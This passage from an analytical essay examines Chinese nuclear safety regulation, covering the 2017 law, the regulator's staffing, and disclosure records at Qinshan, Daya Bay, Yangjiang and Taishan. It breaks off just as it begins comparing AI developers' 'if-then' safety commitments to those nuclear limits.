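The law goes less far on independence. The 2016 reviewers wanted the law to establish the NNSA as an independent body, separate from anyone who could unduly influence it. Article 4 lists independent supervision among the principles of nuclear safety work, and Article 6 gives the task to the State Council's department for nuclear safety supervision. Another article forbids the regulator to commission technical reviews from bodies with an interest in the applicant, which deals with the problem of the subcontractors. The law also provides for regional offices and on-site inspectors, and it requires the authorities to build their capacity to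 regulate.

But the law doesn't name the NNSA, give its head a fixed term or protect its budget. The cabinet can therefore reorganise the regulator without asking the legislature to change the law. It did so within months, when the environment ministry became the Ministry of Ecology and Environment in March 2018, though the NNSA came through that reform intact. The regulator's independence is now an accepted legal principle with few guarantees, which is an improvement on 2010 but falls short of what the reviewers asked for.

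The law is more specific about disclosure. The regulator must publish its licensing decisions, its inspection reports and information on the general state of safety. Operators must publish their safety management rules, the condition of their facilities, their radioactive discharges and an annual safety report, and must consult the public on major safety matters that affect it. State and commercial secrets are exempt, and officials and companies mostly decide what counts as one. Publication strengthens a regulator of state companies, because a finding that people have read is harder to withdraw quietly.

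The fines are modest for companies of this size. An operator that builds or runs a reactor without a licence can be fined up to 5 million yuan, and the managers responsible can be fined personally. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, which sell for about 0.4 yuan each, so the maximum fine equals roughly half a day's sales. The NNSA can also stop a reactor, which costs the company about twice the maximum fine every day. To use this power, it has to be willing to take electricity off the grid, perhaps in a province that is short of it, so its standing in the government matters more than the size of the fines.

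China's other nuclear law, the Atomic Energy Law, took even longer. The CAEA wrote the draft, which dealt mainly with developing the industry. The 2016 reviewers worried that it might conflict with the safety law or limit the NNSA's powers, and recommended keeping safety matters out of it. They had some reason for concern, as the 2010 team had noticed that China's 2003 law on radioactive pollution listed promoting nuclear energy among its purposes. The NNSA negotiated with the CAEA over the draft. The legislature passed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. This order helped the regulator, because the NNSA's powers had already been in force for eight years when the industry got its own law.

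### Towards a hundred reactors

Global Times' *China's environment authority adds nuclear power safety divisions amid industry expansion* (2026) reports that the ministry's recruitment notice for the next civil service examination revealed two new departments in October 2026. One supervises the construction of nuclear power plants and the other supervises their operation. In 2016 a single department covered both, along with research reactors.

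Dividing the inspection of building sites and running plants between two departments makes sense because inspectors who cover both can easily neglect the running plants. A building site has deadlines, such as the day the concrete arrives, while a running plant usually has none until something goes wrong. But the division is only an improvement if each department has enough staff, and the newspaper does not give the number of posts.

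Dong Baotong, the NNSA's administrator, expects nearly 100 licensed reactors by 2030, up from 65. That means eight or nine more each year, and the NNSA must review the final safety report and approve fuel loading for each. To match the American regulator's 2024 staffing per reactor, it would need about 3,000 people. By 2016 it also had agreements with regulators in 18 countries, many of which planned to buy Chinese reactors. The IAEA's reviewers urged it to tell them promptly and frankly about any safety problems in the designs.

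New recruits will take time to help. In 2010, candidates for nuclear safety inspector needed at least three years' experience in managing nuclear safety, or five in engineering, before taking the written and oral examinations. If the rule still applies, a graduate who joins in 2027 with no experience could start inspecting reactors in 2030 at the earliest.

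## Do the plants follow the rules when it is costly?

The NNSA has few experienced inspectors, so it depends on the companies to report their own mistakes. But reporting a fault can keep a reactor off the grid for months, news of an embarrassing one can alarm people in Hong Kong, and a control room operator who admits an error may lose a licence that took ten years to earn. Most of what outsiders know about the plants comes from information that companies provided despite these risks.

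### What the operating record can show

Operators and regulators rate events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7, with level 0 for deviations with no safety significance. Chernobyl and Fukushima were level 7, and Three Mile Island was level 5. Dong Baotong, the NNSA's administrator, said on 13 August 2026 that no event at a Chinese nuclear facility had ever reached level 2, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *陸2030年 核電機組上看百台* (UDN).

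By a rough count, Chinese reactors have run for more than a combined 600 years, so this is a good record if the ratings are right. But INES ratings mostly reflect how much harm an event did and how many layers of protection were left, and they cover only problems that somebody has found. At Davis-Besse, an American plant in Ohio, acid from the cooling water ate almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel over several years. The plant's record looked clean until workers found the hole in 2002. The event was then rated level 3, although no radioactivity had escaped.

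Smaller events are more common. Kyodo, a Japanese news agency, counted about 130 abnormal shutdowns, six of them more serious than the rest, and over 500 abnormal events at power plants and other nuclear facilities in the NNSA's published reports for 2011 to 2024. The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, relayed Kyodo's count in *中国核反应堆因故障发生130次异常停堆* (2026). At Ningde in June 2015, for example, the control rod drives of unit 3 lost all power, which automatically drops the rods and stops the reactor.

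Chinese reactors ran for roughly 500 reactor-years in that period, so each had an abnormal shutdown about once every four years on average. That is not a bad rate, especially for a fleet with so many new plants, since faults are most common in new plants.

The IAEA also collects figures on unplanned capability loss, the share of a plant's possible output that it loses to faults and other causes within its management's control, not counting outages scheduled at least four weeks ahead. According to the IAEA's *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor*, Chinese reactors lost 0.5 per cent in 2022, 0.4 per cent in 2023 and 0.2 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure equals about 17 hours of lost output per reactor. Canadian reactors lost 4.6 per cent that year and French reactors lost 8 per cent.

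A low loss does not prove that a plant is safe. France lost 22.5 per cent in 2022, largely because EDF had stopped reactors to look for cracks in emergency cooling pipes. A company that put off the inspections and kept its reactors running would have had a much lower loss. The Chinese figures are so low that they probably do reflect well-run plants with new equipment, but they do not show how a Chinese company would act if it suspected such cracks.

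States supply the data in the IAEA's annual reports, and the IAEA doesn't revise the entries. FactWire, a Hong Kong news agency, searched the reports for shutdowns that Chinese plants blamed on human factors. It found 428 hours at Taishan 1, 328 at Haiyang 2 and 264 at Ningde 3, all in the reactors' first year of operation. The other 33 reactors that China started between 2011 and 2020 reported none in their first year. Their new crews may have avoided every error that would stop a plant, but it's also possible that some analysts attributed such shutdowns to equipment.

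Company claims raise a similar doubt. *China Is on Track to Being World's Top Nuclear Energy Producer* (Lin, 2026) reports that CGN claimed "zero unplanned shutdowns" at its 28 reactors in 2025. At the rate in Kyodo's figures, 28 reactors would have about seven a year. CGN's plants may have improved a great deal, or the company may define "unplanned" more narrowly.

WANO, the operators' association, has its own indicators, including automatic shutdowns, workers' radiation doses and leaking fuel. They would allow a good comparison, but companies choose which scores to make public and have no reason to release bad ones.

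OSART missions give outsiders a closer view of daily work. In June 2025 a team spent 17 days at San'ao, a new CGN station on the east coast, before the first fuel was loaded. The IAEA (2025) praised the management's commitment and its digital quality control, but found three weaknesses. The plant needed to train its staff better in techniques for avoiding errors. It had not yet fully formalised its guides for severe accidents or its arrangements for mobile equipment. Staff did not consistently follow the safety rules when working on or near live electrical equipment.

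The NNSA had told running plants to complete their severe accident guides by the end of 2013, but San'ao was not running yet and still had time to fill the gap in its guides. The finding about live equipment is better evidence of how staff treat the rules, because they broke them during a visit they knew about.

Outsiders get most of their detail on individual events from the NNSA's notices. The notice on a 2021 shutdown at a plant in Jiangsu province attributed it to a faulty part in the manual shutdown circuit. The shutdown was the plant's fourth event of the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fourth Nuclear Accident Near West Sea*. The plant analyzed the cause itself, as is normal in other countries. Foreign reporters can count and compare these notices, but they can't find events that operators never reported.

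### Broken columns at Qinshan

The first Qinshan reactor had a serious fault in 1998. Thirty-three steel columns below its core guided measuring instruments up into the fuel. Staff had trouble pushing some of the instruments in, so the company sent a camera down when it opened the reactor for refuelling that July. The camera showed damage to 23 of the columns. Bolts had turned, and loose pieces had scraped the steel lining at the bottom of the reactor vessel.

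According to Nuclear Engineering International, the ordinary flow of cooling water had worn the structures out, so the original columns and bolts were too weak. This was a design error, not a mistake by the operators. Westinghouse fitted thicker columns with larger bolts, which also vibrate at a higher frequency and so respond less to the flow. The plant was the only one whose design the NNSA had reviewed after construction began, but a reviewer could easily have missed the error anyway, because this kind of vibration is hard to calculate in a reactor with no predecessor.

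The company handled the repair thoroughly. It consulted foreign experts in October 1998 and then invited bids. Westinghouse turned the whole lower structure, which weighed about 60 tonnes with its bracing, upside down, replaced all 33 columns and searched the pipes for loose parts. It finished on site on 17 June 1999. Nobody could replace the reactor vessel, so engineers examined the damaged lining for cracks and calculated that the vessel could stay in service. By then the reactor had lost about eleven months of production, or some 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours.

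But the company did not tell the public. India Environment Portal's *Alarm at delay in reactor report* (1999), a press clipping dated 5 July, reports that the Japanese media complained of a one-year delay. The Asahi Shimbun, a leading Japanese newspaper, saw a problem with disclosure as well as with technical standards. Chinese officials confirmed that the plant had closed because of structural flaws, according to India Environment Portal's *China closed nuclear plant quietly in '98* (1999).

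By then, foreign companies had known about the damage for months because the plant had asked them for help, so the silence did not delay the repair. It did affect outside supervision of the plant. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held their first review meeting in April 1999, while the reactor stood open. The Chinese report for that meeting, dated 1998, concluded that several years of operation had shown Qinshan to be safe. The drafters may have finished it before July, and Chinese delegates may have told the others in private, but a reader of the published report would have had no reason to ask about damage. Dong's statement about level 2 implies that Chinese officials rate the damage at level 1 at most.

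### Three weeks at Daya Bay

On 23 May 2010, staff at Daya Bay noticed more radioactive iodine and noble gases than usual in the cooling water of unit 2. One of the fuel rods had a tiny leak. Such leaks happen in reactors everywhere, and plants may keep running as long as the radioactivity in the water stays within set limits. China Daily (2010), citing the company's statement, reported that the level was in the safest of three ranges.

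The Hong Kong government learned of the leak from a journalist at Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, who sent the Security Bureau an enquiry on 14 June. The bureau then had to ask China Light and Power (CLP), the Hong Kong shareholder, what had happened (Hong Kong Security Bureau, *Security Bureau's response to Guangdong Nuclear Power Station incident*, 2010). The government gave the legislature the same account on 30 June (Hong Kong government, *LCQ1*, 2010).

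Radio Free Asia's story was partly wrong, or at least unconfirmed. Its source claimed that a large amount of iodine had escaped into the air and that managers had at first kept the leak from Beijing. GPS Daily's *Small leak at Chinese nuclear plant* reported that CLP denied the story and considered the leak too small to require immediate notice. Hong Kong's radiation monitors showed nothing abnormal, according to World Nuclear News' *Minor fuel failure for Daya Bay 2*. But the three weeks of silence about the leak made CLP's denial harder to believe.

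In 1986 Hong Kong's legislators had asked for a safety committee that could put awkward questions to the plant on Hong Kong's behalf. By 2010 the station had a committee of this sort, with a Hong Kong chairman, Raymond Ho. The committee knew about the leak, and Radio Free Asia's *Plant Accused of Stalling* (2010) shows a page of a committee report that called it a "system abnormality". Ho defended the plant's silence. He thought that announcing such a minor incident would "only trigger public panic".

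The station seems to have broken no rules, because the rules at the time required very little disclosure. Once a month, the Hong Kong company with a share in the plant posted the number of level 0 events on its website, with summaries only for level 1 events. On 23 October 2010 staff found a small radiation leak in a closed-off area, and the public again heard only weeks later, on 16 November, according to Dalton (2011), in *China's Guangdong plant boosts operational transparency*. Hong Kong lawmakers protested.

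In January 2011 the company promised to publish every such event within two working days, with a provisional rating, a summary and an initial assessment of the effects. This was strict by regional standards. According to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council on practice elsewhere, two large Japanese utilities still published monthly. The company made the promise after a broadcaster leaked the news of an event and legislators reacted angrily, pressures that were absent in other Chinese provinces.

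### Six minutes at Yangjiang

On 22 March 2015, a reactor at Yangjiang, another CGN station, was already shut down for maintenance when a crew error stopped a residual heat removal pump, which helps to cool the core after a shutdown. The pump was off for six minutes, and backup pumps started. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nuclear cover-up*, the crew did not log the stoppage, although the rules required it.

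Kai Ji-jung, a professor of nuclear engineering in Hong Kong, told the newspaper that six minutes without the pump was not a big technical problem, and that the missing report was a bigger problem. Regulators learn how crews make mistakes mainly from events that did no harm. Hu Xinmin, a consultant, pointed out that investigators at Fukushima had found small breaches that were not properly reported, which had contributed to complacency.

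Others besides the four culprits must have had some idea of what had happened. According to a former NNSA employee, an alert appeared in the central control room as soon as the pump stopped, and the controllers called the maintenance crew to ask about it. Yet the station's records didn't mention the incident for eleven months, and the NNSA, which had inspectors at the plants, didn't find out either.

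CGN discovered the omission in February 2016 and reported it to the environment ministry. The ministry took away the crew leader's senior licence and gave warnings to the other three members. It imposed the penalties on 26 July and posted them on its website soon afterwards. Chen's *Technician shortage in China ‘threatens nuclear plant safety’* dates the posting to May 2016, which hardly fits with penalties imposed in July.

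This case offers both the strongest evidence on record that the rules were internalised and the strongest evidence that they were not. A crew broke a rule because nobody was watching. After the breach had gone undetected for almost a year, their company, CGN, found it and told the regulator, at the price of some damage to its reputation while it was trying to sell reactors abroad. CGN called its search a "self-inspection, self-correction campaign", the usual Chinese term for a drive ordered from above, so the initiative may not have been its own. But if CGN had cared only about its reputation, it could have corrected the log quietly.

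The ministry penalised the crew both for the error with the pump and for hiding it. An operator who expects a penalty for an honest mistake has a reason to conceal the next one. Airlines and nuclear companies in many countries therefore try to be lenient with people who report an error at once and severe with those who hide one. The press accounts do not make clear whether the crew would have kept clean records if they had reported the error that day.

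Greenpeace asked why Hong Kong had not been told, despite an arrangement with Guangdong for passing on news of nuclear events. The Security Bureau would not say whether the plant had informed it. News from the same station has since come out much faster, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Event | Date found | Public heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken columns in Qinshan 1 | July 1998 | July 1999 | About a year |
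| Leaking fuel rod at Daya Bay | 23 May 2010 | 15 June 2010 | 23 days |
| Radiation leak in a closed-off area at Daya Bay | 23 October 2010 | 16 November 2010 | 24 days |
| Unlogged pump stoppage at Yangjiang (March 2015) | February 2016 | August 2016 | Six months, or 17 after the event |
| Tripped feedwater pump at Yangjiang | 15 October 2025 | 16 October 2025 | 1 day |
| Unwanted pump start at Yangjiang | 28 January 2026 | 29 January 2026 | 1 day |

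The October 2025 pump trip happened while staff were restarting a reactor, and another pump took over, according to TVB News' *Operational incident at Yangjiang Nuclear Power Station* (2025). In January 2026 staff made a mistake similar to the one in 2015. They drained the steam generators before cancelling the protection signals, so the emergency feedwater pumps started automatically. This time Guangdong's emergency office informed Hong Kong within a day, and the Hong Kong government's notice, *Yangjiang power plant event reported* (2026), described what the staff had done and gave the event's rating, level 0.

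The improvement is real, but both recent events were trivial, and a company has little to lose by announcing such events promptly. A better test is a fault that could keep a large reactor off the grid for months. China had one at Taishan in 2021, ten years after the two-day rule was introduced, and foreign media reported it first.

According to The Epoch Times, the authorities stopped publishing figures for the plants' radioactive discharges in 2024, the year when foreign media compared those figures unfavourably with the planned releases from Fukushima. If that is right, it is hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Safety Law, which requires operators to publish their discharges. Operators may still publish figures for each plant, but anyone who wants a national total would have to add them up.

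### Two hundred defects

In April 2026 Kyodo published the results of another search through the NNSA's reports. Kyodo News' *Over 200 defects, concerns found at Chinese nuclear plants* counts at least 200 cases of defective construction or trouble between 2011 and 2024. The best described are these:

- At Ningde, tests with water under pressure in late 2011 revealed leaks in steam generator tubes. Four other Chinese stations later found similar problems. The NNSA wrote that the operators "lacked experience and technical ability".
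- At Hongyanhe, in February 2013, workers found that a tank of reserve cooling water had bent out of shape. The builders had not followed the drawings, which the NNSA blamed on a "lack of safety awareness".
- At Sanmen and Haiyang, the main pipes of the AP1000 reactors had the wrong thickness and curvature.
- At Taishan, some concrete was weaker than the standard allowed.
- At Fuqing, somebody left a foreign object inside a reactor. In a separate case there, workers ignored the manuals and damaged important equipment.

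A Japanese expert told Kyodo that some of this was "beyond common sense" and could have led to serious accidents if nobody had noticed. According to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, Hajime Matsukubo, who helps run a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, said China generally builds its plants faster and more cheaply than the United States, Europe or Japan. He implied that building this quickly has drawbacks.

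Kyodo also mentions that Sanmen and Haiyang started four to five years late. The pipes can explain only part of the delay, since the new coolant pumps were late as well.

The count of 200 cases doesn't show whether Chinese builders are careful or careless. It comes to about fourteen a year, including problems at running plants, in a programme that brought more than 40 reactors into operation over those fourteen years and usually had more than 20 under construction. The builders of a single reactor normally record thousands of small departures from the drawings, so the NNSA's reports contain only the cases it thought worth explaining to the whole industry. A regulator with a lower threshold would have published far more.

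Every construction-site fault that Kyodo describes was found before the reactor ran, when it could still be repaired without radiation. The clearest case is Ningde, where a water test meant to detect leaking tubes found them and the company paid for the repair. The repair was evidently expensive, since the NNSA complained that the leaks had wasted a massive amount of labour and material.

The NNSA also deserves credit for writing and publishing the reports, in which it accused large state companies, whose heads are as senior as its own, of lacking skill and safety awareness. Companies have occasionally been open too. In December 2017, before Taishan 1 had started, CGN announced that it was replacing faulty parts of a deaerator at the plant, a vessel that removes oxygen from water, according to AFP's *Defects found at China nuclear reactor project* (2017).

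The causes the NNSA gave suggest the opposite. Builders who ignore a drawing and workers who ignore a manual are likely to do it again, unlike a factory that has produced one bad batch of steel. Ningde and Hongyanhe were among the plants that China began in the rush before Fukushima, when companies had to find experienced welders and supervisors for two dozen reactors at once. That makes their faults easier to understand, but China is building on the same scale again. Kyodo gives no yearly figures, so its count can't show whether the industry learned.

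China seems good at catching defects that leave a trace in steel or concrete, because a plant must pass a test for each of them before it can start. These include Daya Bay's missing foundation bars, though the builders caught them one inspection late. The record is much weaker on faults that only the people involved know about. The only known case is Yangjiang, where a crew left a pump out of the log, and outsiders know of it only because the company disclosed it. There is no way to estimate how many other crews have done the same.

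### Regulating habits

Nuclear engineers call the habits that would prevent such omissions "safety culture," a term the IAEA's advisers introduced after Chernobyl. In a plant with a good safety culture, people put safety first without being told. They stop when something looks odd, report their own errors, and expect their managers to thank them for it.

The Nuclear Safety Law requires the authorities and the operators to foster safety culture, but a regulator can't specify it in a licence like the thickness of a pipe, and an inspector can hardly cite a company for having the wrong attitude. Regulators who supervise safety culture look for patterns in behaviour. After Davis-Besse, the American NRC began to sort its ordinary inspection findings by the habit behind them, such as taking a shortcut with a procedure or leaving a known problem unsolved. If the same habit turns up in several findings,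 the plant has to explain it. Inspectors can also interview staff without their managers, or compare the number of problems that workers report with the number that inspectors find. A plant where workers report almost nothing is more worrying than one where they report many problems.

The IRRS team that visited in July 2025 credited China with "promoting a healthy nuclear safety culture", but it also advised the NNSA to establish and carry out "a comprehensive safety culture oversight programme", according to the IAEA. Chinese authorities have plenty of experience in promoting values through slogans, training and campaigns, and CGN responded to the Yangjiang case with a similar "safety culture re-education" campaign for all its staff. In the team's view, the regulator still lacked a regular way to check whether such efforts work.

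The same team praised the NNSA's regular meetings with the industry's senior managers. Such meetings help the regulator and the industry agree on priorities, but they would not have uncovered the stopped pump, because the people who knew about it worked on one shift in one plant. To reach them, an oversight programme needs inspectors who spend time in control rooms and maintenance halls and know the work well enough to notice a suspiciously tidy log.

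At San'ao, the OSART team wanted shift staff to learn some simple techniques. Before a job, the crew talks through what could go wrong. A worker points at a valve and reads out its label before turning it, and a colleague repeats an instruction back before carrying it out. Each of these takes a minute or two, many times a day, in a plant where managers want the maintenance finished. One such check before the draining at Yangjiang in January 2026 would probably have shown that the protection signals were still on.

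Chen's sources blamed the Yangjiang case partly on a shortage of trained technicians, and China has roughly doubled its reactor fleet since. New stations take experienced operators from old ones, so the old stations lose some of the people who would stop a job to ask a question. The companies could slow hiring and openings until they have trained enough replacements, but each month that a finished 1,000-megawatt reactor sits idle for lack of a crew costs about 300 million yuan in lost electricity sales.

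## What did the fuel failures at Taishan show?

Taishan 1, one of the two EPRs that China bought from France, was shut down from July 2021 to August 2022 because some of its fuel rods had leaked. With a net output of 1,660 megawatts, it lost about 15 billion kilowatt-hours of generation, worth about 6 billion yuan at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A planned refuelling would have caused part of that loss anyway, but the company accepted the rest even though the reactor was still within its operating limits. The dispute is over the months before the shutdown, when radioactive gas was building up in the cooling water and, according to the French account, the NNSA raised the limit on it.

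### Leaking rods and the limits on them

Splitting uranium produces gases, mainly xenon and krypton, which collect in the narrow gap between the fuel pellets and the cladding. If the cladding wears through or cracks, part of the gas escapes into the reactor's cooling water, where a treatment system extracts it. Most of the radioactivity comes from a form of xenon that loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so if the same rods keep leaking at the same rate, the level in the water stops rising after a few weeks. A level that climbs for months usually means that more rods are leaking or that the holes are growing.

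One leaking rod does little harm, because the reactor circuit and the containment still hold the gas. Regulators limit the amount of gas in the water mainly because a steam generator tube could burst, which would let radioactive water into the clean steam side and could let some of the gas escape outdoors. More radioactivity in the circuit also exposes maintenance crews to higher doses. Water that gets into a damaged rod can widen the hole and wash out grains of uranium.

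The plant's operating rules limit radioactivity in the reactor coolant. *Decoding News From Taishan*, published by the French nuclear society SFEN, explains that below this limit, staff measure more often and remove the leaking fuel at the next planned stop, while above it, the plant shuts down to remove the fuel. A French reactor last had to stop mid-cycle for this reason in the 1990s.

France has changed its own limit more than once. In 2001, rods in 28 fuel assemblies at the Cattenom 3 reactor had worn through where they rubbed against their supports. According to an IAEA review quoted by a contributor to *Taishan nuclear reactor Xenon problem*, a thread on a physics forum, the French regulator then capped the gases in reactors of that size at 100 gigabecquerels (100 billion radioactive decays a second) per tonne of water, or 50 if the leaking rods were fairly new. The contributor adds,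 attributing the information to EDF, that France later relaxed the cap to 150.

### From the first gas to the restart

Operators at Taishan 1 detected the increase after the reactor's first refuelling in October 2020, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Taishan spent three days in the spotlight*. On 5 April 2021 the plant briefly released gas into the air while staff were operating the waste gas system. The NNSA rated the release as level 0 and put the amount at 0.00044 per cent of the annual limit.

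In late May, Framatome, which had designed the reactor and supplied its fuel, approached the US Department of Energy. On 3 June it formally asked for a waiver so that it could use American technical data to help the plant, and on 8 June it asked the department to hurry. CNN's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021) made both requests public on 14 June. In the second, a Framatome expert called the situation "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public". CNN also reported that the department grants such waivers for only two reasons, one of which is an imminent radiological threat, so the phrase may not have meant that there had been an accident. Three days after the second request, Framatome told CNN that the plant was operating within its safety parameters.

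The plant's operator, TNPJVC, a joint venture of CGN and EDF, had published a statement on the evening of 13 June, after the first press enquiries. It said that both reactors met all the rules and that radiation around the site was normal, but did not mention the gas. EDF mentioned the gas the next day, calling it a known phenomenon, and asked for an extraordinary board meeting. On 15 June a foreign ministry spokesman said that "safety is guaranteed", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China says no abnormality in radiation levels around nuclear plant* (2021).

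The environment ministry and the NNSA gave the first Chinese explanation on 16 June, estimating that about five of more than 60,000 rods had damaged cladding. The German broadcaster DW quotes the ministry as calling a small amount of such damage "inevitable", because of factors in manufacturing, transport and loading that nobody can fully control. The CAEA, which promotes the industry, assured the IAEA that there had been no release of radiation, and the IAEA (2021) passed this on. The assurance was presumably meant to cover only the fuel problem, since the NNSA had reported the small release in April.

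TNPJVC's board met on 22 July, more than five weeks after EDF, which owns 30 per cent of the company, had asked for the meeting. EDF then announced that the readings were still below the Taishan limits but that the situation was "evolving". It said that in France it would have shut the reactor down to find out what was happening and stop it from getting worse. An EDF executive told reporters that the matter was "not urgent", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *France would have shut down reactor if it saw a fault* (2021).

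CGN announced the shutdown eight days later, according to World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*. It said the reactor could have kept running, but Chinese and French engineers had agreed to stop it as a precaution because it was the first EPR in the world. The reactor reconnected to the grid on 15 August 2022.

### Did the NNSA raise the limit?

According to Framatome's memo, Taishan's limit originally matched the French one. As more rods failed, the NNSA raised it to more than double, and by 30 May the reactor had reached 90 per cent of the new limit. Framatome suspected that the operator would ask for another increase. CNN described the Chinese NNSA as a military agency, apparently confusing it with the American NNSA.

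The ministry called CNN's story false, but its denial was narrow. According to CGTN's *China says no leak at Taishan Nuclear Power Plant* (2021), the ministry said the NNSA had not raised any limit on radiation outside the plant. The NNSA had approved a limit on the gas in the cooling water, which the ministry described as an operational matter. The ministry did not say what that limit was or whether it was higher than the previous one.

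Both sides were probably describing the same decision. Framatome's memo referred to "off-site dose limits", but it also said that exceeding the limit would force the reactor to shut down, which fits a limit on radioactivity in the cooling water. Engineers calculate such a limit partly from the dose that people nearby would receive in an accident. Raising it allows a larger dose in that accident without changing radiation levels outside the plant during normal operation.

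The only public figures in gigabecquerels come from the French newspaper Le Figaro. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reproduced them in a December 2021 memo.

| Quantity | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| French limit | 150 gigabecquerels per tonne, then shutdown within 48 hours | Le Figaro, in the Japanese memo |
| Original limit at Taishan | In line with the French one | Framatome, in CNN |
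| Later limit at Taishan | More than double the original | Framatome, in CNN |
| Level in late May 2021 | About twice the French limit | Le Figaro, in the Japanese memo |
| Level on 30 May 2021 | 90 per cent of the later Taishan limit | Framatome, in CNN |

These figures are consistent. Twice the French limit is 300 gigabecquerels per tonne. If that was 90 per cent of the new Taishan limit, the new limit was about 333, or 2.2 times the French one. Le Figaro's figures may also have come from Framatome or EDF, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent. But no Chinese body has published a contradictory figure, and an increase of roughly this size is most likely.

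### Why the IAEA standards don't settle it

The IAEA's design volume requires every plant to have operational limits, and its operation volume requires the operator to follow them. Neither sets a specific limit on gas in the cooling water. The operator derives one from the plant's safety analysis, and the national regulator decides whether to accept it.

There are good reasons for this. The same number of leaking rods gives different readings in two reactors if one has more water or removes the gas faster. The consequences of a burst tube also depend on the reactor's size and how close people live. SFEN's engineers considered the Chinese values about average internationally, and EDF called the Taishan thresholds "consistent with international practices". Both had some interest in calming the public about a French reactor. Still, France evidently has a strict limit, and a country that allows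 more is not breaking an IAEA rule.

Changing a limit isn't a breach in itself either. Taishan's first limit may have been a French figure, chosen because no older EPR existed to learn from. A new calculation could then have shown that the plant was safe with more gas. The change looks bad because the NNSA apparently made it while the reactor was approaching the old limit. A regulator can defend that only by publishing the calculation, or at least by showing it to other regulators. If the NNSA did show it to other regulators, none has described it publicly.

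A higher limit also helped keep the leak quiet. A reactor that exceeds its limit has to shut down, and a shutdown is hard to hide. Below the limit, the same leak is routine, which is probably why nobody announced it for eight months.

### Broken springs

IRSN, the French technical institute that succeeded IPSN, gave the fuller explanation of the cause in *Retour d'expérience des projets d'EPR dans le monde* (2022), written for a public debate on new reactors in France. Metal grids hold the 265 rods of a fuel assembly in place, and small springs in the grids press against each rod. According to IRSN, the rods leaked because some springs at the bottom of the core had broken.

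The springs broke through stress corrosion, in which metal under tension slowly cracks in hot water. The tension was left over from manufacture. Neutrons normally relax it quickly, but few reach the lowest grid at the edge of an EPR core because the fuel pellets start above that grid. Taishan 1 had also raised its power slowly after its first start, so the springs spent longer under tension. All the leaking rods had been at the edge of the core during the first cycle.

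Similar springs had broken in French reactors before, and for some years EDF had been using heat-treated grids with much lower tension. The first fuel for Taishan dates from 2013, which may be why its grids were not heat-treated. The fault therefore lay mainly in French manufacturing and design. The operator contributed only by starting the reactor slowly, which is a normal precaution with a new type of reactor.

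The year before, a whistleblower who worked in the nuclear industry had given a different account to CRIIRAD, an independent laboratory that campaigns on radioactivity. CRIIRAD's *Request for clarification concerning the cladding rupture incident* (2021), a letter to the French regulator, gives his estimate that about 70 rods in about 30 assemblies were damaged. He blamed abnormal vibration, which he attributed to the shape of the bottom of the EPR's reactor vessel.

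IRSN found that the assemblies did vibrate. Uneven flow at the bottom of the vessel made them sway about once a second, which wore down their grids where they touched the steel structure around the core. The designer had not predicted this from its tests on a one-fifth scale model. But IRSN treated the swaying as a separate problem from the broken springs. The whistleblower also mentioned broken springs and missing grid plates, so he seems to have known what the inspectors saw but attributed too much of it to one cause.

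The whistleblower's count of 70 failed rods is still unconfirmed, though IRSN describes "numerous" leaks, which is hard to reconcile with the NNSA's estimate of five. The NNSA's estimate may have been honest. Engineers cannot count leaking rods while a reactor is running, so they infer the number from the gas, and more rods may have failed in the six weeks before the shutdown. Even 70 rods would be 0.11 per cent of the core, below the 0.25 per cent, or about 160 rods, that the NNSA says the plant was designed to tolerate.

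### What France did with the news

The French Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) was examining EDF's application to start its own EPR at Flamanville. *Taishan EPR* (2021), a short ASN notice, records that on 12 June, two days before CNN's report, ASN offered the NNSA technical talks. The NNSA agreed, and on 16 June it briefed the regulators of the other EPR countries through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, the same day it spoke to the Chinese public.

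EDF then replaced 64 assemblies meant for the edge of Flamanville's first core with heat-treated ones. IRSN approved the plan in January 2023. EDF's annual report to investors, the *Universal Registration Document 2022*, describes the damage at Taishan only as "mechanical wear on certain assembly components". When ASN authorised the start of the reactor, it also set out how EDF must use experience from other EPRs, according to ASN's 2024 report. The swaying has been harder to fix. By April 2025 EDF had decided to rearrange Flamanville's core because of what had happened at Taishan, according to *Problems for new Flamanville reactor are piling up* (van Evert, 2025), an article in an anti-nuclear newsletter.

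The exchange between regulators made a French reactor safer because the NNSA shared what it knew with people who could use it. The public in both countries learned much less. The Chinese authorities released neither the limit nor the readings. On the French side, Framatome spoke publicly of a "performance issue" while its expert was writing to Washington about a threat. CRIIRAD asked ASN for the levels of gas and iodine in the water, and whether ASN would have stopped such a reactor much earlier in France. Iodine matters more to health than xenon because it collects in the thyroid, but the ministry's reply to CNN dealt only with the gas.

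The evidence doesn't show that anyone near Taishan was harmed, or why the NNSA approved the limit. Guangdong's need for electricity is an obvious possible reason. Stopping mid-cycle for repairs also requires an extra outage, whereas waiting would have let the operator make them during the next refuelling, which CRIIRAD put about six months away. French operators, too, wait for refuelling when a leak is below their limit.

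The order of events is more awkward for the Chinese side. For eight months, while only the French partners and the NNSA knew of the leak, the reactor kept running and the limit was apparently raised. Less than seven weeks after the leak became news, CGN shut the reactor down at great expense, although it was still below the limit. Publicity may have forced the shutdown, but the leak was also getting worse during those weeks, and EDF was pressing for a shutdown in the boardroom. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these led CGN to act.

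## Do Chinese AI safety commitments have the supports that the nuclear standards had?

Companies that build the most capable AI models now make promises that resemble the gas limit at Taishan. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and promise to add protections or withhold a model if it proves too capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by researchers from many countries, calls these promises "if-then commitments". In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

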